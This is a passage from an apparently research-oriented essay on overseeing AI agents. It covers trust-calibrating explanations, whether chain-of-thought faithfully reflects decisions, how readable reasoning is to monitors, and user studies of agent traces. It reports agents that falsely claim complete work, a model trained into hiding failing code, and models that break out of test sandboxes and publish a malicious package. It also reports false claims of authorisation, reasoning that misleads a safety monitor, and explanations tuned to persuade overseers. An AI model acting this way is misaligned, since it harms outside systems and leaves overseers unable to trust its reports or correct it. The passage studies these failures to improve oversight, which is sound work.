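| Right labels that people overrode needlessly | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

With 40 right labels and 10 wrong ones, the hit rate rose from about 77% to 90%, and the correct rejection rate rose from about 53% to 76%. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages rises from about 0.8 to 2.0, while the bias toward accepting hardly changes, so people became much better at knowing when to step in. Their trust was also 34% higher with the trained self-assessment. In the second round, trust was 52% higher, and reliance and accuracy improved similarly.

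Both programs used the loop, so these results show the value of accurate self-assessment more than the value of the loop. Warmsley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020) that comes closer to testing the loop. A system gave people a cue only when it detected too much or too little trust, and this improved both trust and team performance. A request for help tells the overseer which labels to doubt without explaining why the program chose them, but someone with five seconds may not be able to use more than that.

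The threshold rule in the first round has the worrying side effect that people who ignore warnings because they trust the program too much would get fewer warnings. The rule adapts the program's requests for help to the person's habits without correcting those habits. The threshold started at 50% and fell by five points each time a person ignored a request, so the program asked less often. After six ignored requests, the threshold would be 20%, and the program would announce that it needed no help with a label in which it had only 30% confidence.

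### A proposal for emergencies

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose a feedback loop for emergency teams, whose members have no time to rate their trust. Sensors would record brain activity, heart rhythm and eye movements, from which software would estimate workload, stress and emotion. Rules would then combine these estimates with the agent's recent performance to classify trust as low, medium or high. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that categories overlap, so a workload of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, counts as two thirds medium and one third high.

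The agent would then change the timing, length, detail and form of its explanations. An overloaded drone operator might hear only "Clear path detected. High certainty." and get detailed maps once things were calmer. Fernando and colleagues propose this design but report no trials of it.

One of their rules infers low trust whenever workload is high or emotion is negative. A firefighter in a burning building would probably meet both conditions even while trusting the agent completely. More troubling, when the agent performs badly, the framework recommends "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust" and indicators of confidence to reinforce the impression of competence. If the agent really is performing badly, the overseer is right to lose trust, and reassurance would undo that. Fernando and colleagues call for safeguards against miscalibrated trust, but they also state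 that the explanations' ultimate goal is to increase trust and reduce workload.

### Informing or persuading

An agent that adjusts its explanations until trust rises may be persuading its overseer to drop doubts that are supposed to be a check on it. Research on trust repair suggests which explanations such an agent could learn to give. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation for a failure and admitting a problem of integrity was the least effective. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021), human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, and machine-like agents by blaming something else. An agent that aimed only to restore trust would blame whichever cause suited its appearance, regardless of what had gone wrong.

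An agent might also learn to regain trust by being charming. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a funny apology restores trust better than an ordinary one, and they expect it to do so after minor errors. If they are right, a joke could restore trust without giving people any information about whether the robot will make the same error again.

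The usual reply is that the agent can aim for accurate trust instead of high trust. Warmsley and colleagues write that they do not aim to inflate trust, and that it rose as a by-product of calibration. If an agent aiming for accurate trust is right 60% of the time and its overseer expects 80%, it would have to point out its weaknesses, even though trust would fall.

I find this reply convincing as far as the aim goes, but it depends on the agent knowing how reliable it is.

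If the agent wrongly believes that it is right 90% of the time, and the overseer correctly expects 60%, the agent will treat justified doubt as underreliance and try to talk the overseer out of it. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially when a complex system faces a new situation. The estimate of the agent's reliability would therefore have to come at least partly from an error record that someone else keeps.

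Aiming for accurate trust also doesn't guarantee honest explanations, because a false reason can bring trust to the right overall level while the overseer still doubts the wrong actions. One way to limit this is to let the agent adapt the length and timing of an explanation but not the reason it gives. A hurried overseer would hear "price estimated", and one with more time would read how the agent made the estimate. If either overseer's trust dropped, the agent would not give them a more flattering account.

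## Does a language-model agent's own account say why it acted?

Unlike the coffee agent, a language-model agent has no goal-plan tree to read its reasons from. It writes its explanations the same way it writes everything else, so they can easily be plausible without being faithful.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and calculates which short piece of text, or token, is likely to come next. It adds one token, processes the longer text and repeats. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools such as a web browser. A program gives the model the user's instructions and a list of the tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to open a ticket page. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The loop ends when the model writes a final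 message to the user.

Many agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to write out extended reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Much of this training rewards only the final result, so the reasoning changes in whatever way improves that result.

A language-model agent can give three accounts of an action: its reasoning beforehand, its summary afterwards, and its answer if the user asks about it. Suppose the aquarium agent can't find the youth price. It might write in its reasoning, "No youth price found, so I'll assume $25," but mention in its summary only that it compared annual passes with daily tickets. The user might then ask where the price came from. Only the reasoning can have helped cause the action, because it came first. The model writes the summary and the answer by continuing a transcript in which the action has already happened, much as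 an outsider could after reading the same transcript.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt an agent's own account. It argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their output, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. A model may also give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to agree with its user.

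### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's action, so researchers set up cases where they know part of it. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model's answer changes to C when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

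Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with a hint on each question that points to a wrong option. It switches to the hinted option on 60 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 15 of them, so it scores 25%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. But a model's answers also vary from run to run. If 6 answers change to the hinted options by chance in a second run without hints, the hints probably caused only about 54 of the 60 switches, and the score is closer to 28% (15 out of 54).

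In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the test to reasoning models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, but that reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) made that comparison by inserting cues into prompts, as Turpin and colleagues had done.

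The result depends heavily on whether researchers examine a model's reasoning or its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figure because they come from searching for words such as "professor", and a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that the remark decided its answer. Still, an overseer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

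*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's remark only prompts the model to check option C first, and the model then chooses C because of that check. The written check is a real cause of the answer, even though the account omits the remark. The objection is fair, but an overseer may need to know about the omitted cause. If an agent follows an instruction in a web page advert to pick a certain shop, but cites only the shop's low prices, the overseer would want to know about the advert even if the prices are real and also played a part.

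### Changing the reasoning or the situation

Another test is to edit the agent's written reasoning and see whether what follows changes. A researcher might change the aquarium agent's assumed price from $25 to $35 before the agent continues. If the total rises accordingly, the agent used the written price. If the total stays the same, the price used in the total came from somewhere else.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used tests of this kind, including one that added mistakes to the reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), the earlier paper found that measured faithfulness on eight multiple-choice benchmarks rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. All the models came from one family, so the pattern might not hold for others.

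An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a capable model may notice the planted mistake and correct it without saying so. *RFEval* (2026) finds these unstated corrections more likely in tasks where a model has to correct every error to reach a conclusion. The 2023 study acknowledges that it could not confirm which accounts were faithful, because it had no independent view of the models' internal reasoning.

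There is some evidence that an agent's written reasoning affects its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, its action followed the inserted reasoning.

An agent's action can follow from its stated conclusion even when the conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested these steps separately in a poker simulator that has a reference action for every decision. The weak step was from reasoning to conclusion. In about a third of its interpretable errors, Haiku, a small Claude model, estimated the inputs correctly but contradicted a rule it had just restated. It was too cautious in 99.5% of its misapplications,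 so someone who read only the rule would have expected bolder play. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

A third approach changes the situation instead of the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes tests that alter the factors a model named as decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If an agent says it chose a hotel because it was the cheapest, a researcher can raise the price above that of the next-cheapest hotel. If the agent still books the first hotel, its explanation was at best incomplete. People can also test an explanation by using it to predict the agent's choice, as Langley and colleagues proposed for autonomous agents generally. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but passing it doesn't rule out other causes, such as an advert that appeared in both versions.

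### When the reasoning has to be written down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that written reasoning is incomplete but argue that it is still valuable for oversight. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They focus on monitorability, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. The reasoning can reveal misbehaviour even if it omits some of what produced the action.

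Their argument rests partly on how transformers work, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model has written. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each performs one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 200 steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results at least twice. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which people can usually understand because models learn from human writing.

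Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model writes out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour in that case, but the model could stop writing out its reasoning without losing any ability.

This distinction helps explain the hint results. A model can copy a professor's answer without any long calculation, so it doesn't need to mention the professor in its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and evidence that it can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise concludes that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning contributes to the answer.

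The necessity argument covers only some of the actions an overseer has to check. Planning a long cyberattack probably requires written reasoning, but deleting the wrong folder takes one command, and guessing a ticket price takes little more. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They also warn that even on a hard task, an agent might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. An overseer who finds a bad intention in the text therefore has good evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the agent can be trusted.

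### Comparing the text with the network's activity

Researchers can also compare a model's account with its activations, the numbers that pass through the network. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as accurately as a language model that read the full text. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate than that language model. This suggests that activations often indicate what the model will do with a hint before it writes anything, but it doesn't prove that the later text has no influence.

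An overseer can learn little else from a probe that predicts hint use. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) attempts a fuller comparison between the network's activity and its written reasoning. Its system, VERITAS, translates the activity at each token into words, showing how ideas emerge and pass between layers. A classifier then uses features of that translation to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. But the translation may itself misdescribe the network.

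Even an accurate reading of the activations may not reveal the reason for an action. Okcu and colleagues found that their agents' networks often represented relevant facts about the grid world more reliably than the agents acted on them. An agent that takes a wrong turn may therefore have had the right information and failed to use it. Editing the activations during the reasoning also gave only limited control over the action, so a fact that researchers can read in the network doesn't necessarily drive the behaviour.

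### How training can change the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not stay monitorable. If developers reward only final results, nothing directly keeps the reasoning readable, and it may drift away from ordinary English as this training is scaled up. Rewarding the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive could make it a poorer guide to the model's decisions. Rewarding good-looking answers could have a similar effect, because the same network writes the answers and the reasoning. New architectures could also let models reason more without writing anything.

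Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning. They used a scale based on *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A judge model rates each text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output), and the score is the geometric mean of the two. The average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. On MMLU-Pro, another question set, it fell only from 3.96 to 3.87.

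They then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1 ÷ length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log(average of P(o_i | x, z_k) over all n reasoning texts)].

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given three other texts for the same prompt. The average is 0.3, so the term in brackets is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that the output was equally likely after all four texts, the term would be zero. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text. Without it, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

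On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings in length. The researchers also tried it on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which training had led to conceal failing solutions to programming tasks. A monitor that read only the reasoning then caught 37.4% of these cases, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

Other training methods aim for more faithful accounts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning that encourages a model to reach its answer through the written reasoning instead of directly from the prompt. *Position* suggests using the altered-situation test as a training objective. In principle, an agent that named price as its reason would then be rewarded only if price really affected its choice. However, *RFEval* compared versions of two families of models with about 7 billion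 parameters and found that the usual reinforcement learning can lower faithfulness, because it can reward a right answer even when the reasoning is incoherent.

The newest models also appear harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' statements up to October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, and said it can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Media reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning between written tokens, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the model does use one, less of its reasoning would have to be written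 down than the 80-layer argument implies, because it could use the same layers several times before writing a token.

Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose several measures of monitorability, including how much better a monitor performs when it sees the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. No leading developer yet reports the full set. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, without which nobody can check a developer's scores.

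### Reports and answers after the work

Most users can see an agent's summary more easily than its reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was typically about 40 characters long. The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record of actions.

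A short report isn't necessarily a bad one, since any summary leaves things out. Reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent, so coverage didn't help predict corrections. The further the agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but instead reads it and edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three reported steps match the plan but only two match the actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich would score this as 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33, where a positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the actions.

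Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for false claims more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's limits, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. The table shows results for four of the models and for all 12 together.

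| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Across all the models, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, either by falsely claiming that the review was complete or by failing to mention that it was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The finding applies to file reviews, and the models tested were not the newest. But the agents could have reported accurately without examining their own inner workings, because the record of which files they had opened was in their context.

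*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed, what a file contains or why its solution works. A developer who tests only the finished program would miss the false description and might rely on it when changing the program later.

Asking the agent afterwards may not reveal how it makes decisions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) reports on pairs of agents playing a foraging game. Each agent chose a location, and the pair foraged at the midpoint of the two choices. Riskier locations offered more reward. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

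When people played this game, those who gave more weight to their partner's outcome were also less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to a non-significant −0.04 after accounting for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's statements about responsibility therefore had little relation to how far it accommodated its partner. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to risk, so other models might behave differently.

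### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a test system and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

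In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. The original model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, or about 1%. In one of them, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

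The researchers also tested the models' stated reasons by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from key points.

| Model | Stated reason | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Added signs that it was real | Noted that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (45%) |
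| Internal research model | The targets are simulated | Added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in every rerun, compared with 14% after a neutral statement |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is part of the exercise | Added a notice forbidding access | Engaged with the target in 23% of reruns, down from 69% |

The reasons the research model and Opus 4.7 gave pass the prediction test here. Opus 4.7 wrongly believed it had permission, but the belief seems to have affected what it did, since adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. For Mythos 5, weakening the stated reason changed what it said but left its actions much the same.

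The edits varied in strength, however. When one line stated unambiguously that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original route for uploading the package, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one. The model may therefore have needed to believe it was in a simulation in order to act, but defended that belief against almost any evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

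The models answered follow-up questions inconsistently. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, the rate was near zero. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% compared with 13%) when told its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation, but it always withdrew the claim when the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system. An overseer would probably learn more by asking an agent for the source of a claim than by asking whether it is sure.

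Anthropic's checks of the activations were less conclusive. One tool describes the network's activity in natural language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, these descriptions contained signs that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result only as weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a separate case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs.

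Newer models gave more candid answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged bias in only about 23% of answers about its own transcript. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same transcripts and asked about bias, they acknowledged it nearly every time. However, they were commenting on another model's actions and may be less candid about their own. Anthropic also found in a separate test that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but it could not identify why Mythos 5 had been so prone to it.

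One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor caught the harm only because the model described it in its reasoning. A monitor that checks the actions alone first, and then again with the reasoning, would have had a chance of catching both incidents.

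## Can a person catch a language-model agent's errors by reading its trace?

An automated monitor can read every line an agent writes, but a person more often comes back to a finished run with a few minutes to decide whether the result is right. They have to rely on the trace, the record of the agent's work that the interface displays. In three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, the web agent from the aquarium task.

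### The standard trace

Magentic-UI displays most of what current agents display. Before the agent starts, the user sees a plan and can edit it. While the agent works, one side of the screen shows a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions, and the other shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. The agent asks for approval before an irreversible action and finishes with a written answer that summarizes how it reached that answer.

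In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 had a wrong result: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve aquarium comparisons. In most of the failed appetizer searches, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the website's appetizer section, although the heading was visible. Such an omission is hard to find in a list of what the agent did. The list was also long, and nine participants found the material verbose or repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed odd.

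The study is good evidence that people who know agents well can miss errors like these, but it can't show how often they would miss them in ordinary work. Ten failures in twelve attempts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the agent sometimes failed.

### Three shorter versions

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three summaries of the trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short text about the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, but left out the sequence of actions. Below the requirements, it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership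 doesn't want to bring guests.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The specification did best but took more than two minutes longer per answer. On wrong answers, it led the flowchart by six judgements, or about 1.8 standard errors even if we treat every judgement as independent. Each design was also tested on its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find.

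Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said the agent's steps "seem logical". The mere presence of supporting evidence reassured others.

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because most failed runs have one too. Suppose an agent is right in 75 runs out of 100, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise an overseer's confidence only from 75% to 77%. Suppose also that a note saying the agent couldn't find a price appears in 5% of right runs and 60% of wrong ones. Seeing that note should lower the overseer's confidence from 75% to 20%. The flowchart displayed the kind of information that barely differs between right and wrong runs,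 while the specification could include the kind that differs substantially. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### Faster, surer and no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

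| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly (of 48) | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports accuracy as a percentage, but only one set of counts fits its averages. By those counts, participants caught the same number of errors with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard trace.

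The last two rows are more worrying. With the standard trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a low rating could have prompted a second look. That difference disappeared with the new interface. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't. One participant said the agent seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark.

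With so few judgements, the interval around the time saving includes zero, and the interval around the rise in participants' confidence when they missed errors only just excludes it. The study could also have missed a real improvement in catching errors. It had 24 wrong answers per interface and would have needed about 86 for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 74%. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which probably narrowed any difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

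Designers therefore face a dilemma, because a trace detailed enough to contain every error is too long to read, and a readable summary can leave the error out. Linking the summary to the details helps only if people know which link to follow. Participants often checked the arithmetic, where they could easily be certain, and missed a mistake elsewhere. They also couldn't check anything outside the trace. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right but were trusting the agent's search to be complete.

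### Settling the choices in advance

If an agent's unstated assumptions cause the trouble, the user could try to settle them while reviewing the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied user involvement in planning and, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that it did not support appropriate trust.

One likely reason is that many choices arise only once the agent is at work. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists them all on one page. It consistently assumed that the user did not live there when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to see theirs. Both plans could have contained the same step, "find the ticket price", and a user who approved it would not have known that the agent's assumption about where they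 lived would depend on the layout of a web page.

Participants liked it when the agent asked clarifying questions, especially when it asked several at once, but asking about every small choice would defeat the purpose of delegating. People also change their minds about what they want. For example, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

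### How closely people watch

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But eleven also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Most described the traces as hard to read. A participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

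*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews and a survey of software practitioners. How closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and also on time and fatigue. They cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, but a request that only asks for permission to run a command gives them neither piece of information. When Magentic-UI asked for approval, four of the twelve participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting.

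*Atlas* (2026) studied researchers who gave agents long tasks. One participant reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent listed the options and gave reasons. Every participant delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they couldn't. Seeing an agent's decisions therefore affects how much work people delegate, as well as how well they check it.

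All these figures come from what people remember and choose to report. Logs of approvals would be more reliable, provided that someone also checked which approved actions were wrong.

### Showing the decisions nobody asked for

Several recent designs show only the choices an agent made without instructions. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel that reads the agent's work as it happens and displays cards about it. Some cards show decisions that the user's request left open. For example, an agent building a potluck website might choose a formula for the number of dishes, and the card would let the user open the code that contains it. Other cards suggest directions the user hasn't considered, such as tracking allergies.

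Sixteen people did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without it, either building a small web tool or producing short videos. The typical wait for the agent was a little over a minute with or without Sidecar.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "Considered alternatives I wouldn't have thought of" (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
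| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With Sidecar, six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, when it took less work to change them. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

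Using Sidecar added more effort than time. People waited about as long as before but spent the wait thinking about the task, and some felt that each suggestion led to another before they had dealt with the last. A designer who didn't write code had no use for cards about algorithms, which she had deliberately left to the agent. Many participants also looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so they may have been less likely to notice errors that Sidecar missed. The tasks had no right answers, so the study can't show whether people caught more mistakes. It lasted an hour, and five participants said they were interested partly because Sidecar was new to them.

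*Agentic Path Maps* (2026), from the University of Washington, tested a similar idea after the agent had finished. Data analysis involves many defensible choices, such as which cases to exclude, and different choices can produce quite different results. Participants stated their beliefs about a question before and after seeing either one analysis by an agent or several that had taken different paths. Those who saw a single analysis relied on it too much. That analysis was valid, so checking it for mistakes would not have revealed that other valid analyses gave different answers.

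Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 novice analysts. The article is AI-written, so its figures deserve some caution. It reports that seeing alternatives reduced the analysts' deference to an extreme result by a standardised 0.63 and added about 138 seconds to their review. At that rate, someone who reviews 20 analyses a day would need an extra 46 minutes. Nine alternatives gave no clear benefit over three, so an agent might get most of the effect from a short list. But experts had prepared these alternatives, and an agent that had to produce its own might offer three versions of the same idea.

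People seem to value learning about these choices. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), participants who used a tool that showed a model's contributions were surprised by how much the model had decided for them. But people can know about a decision without having made it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

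The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the coin flip would have produced 50%. The result is what one would expect if 72% of choices followed the agent and the rest ignored it. The analysts still remembered most of their decisions clearly afterwards, and more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

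Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake. But the analyst's approval mostly repeated the agent's opinion, so a manager who treated it as a second opinion would have been misled. Showing several results side by side may protect against this better than showing one choice with a persuasive reason for it. No study has yet compared the two directly.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

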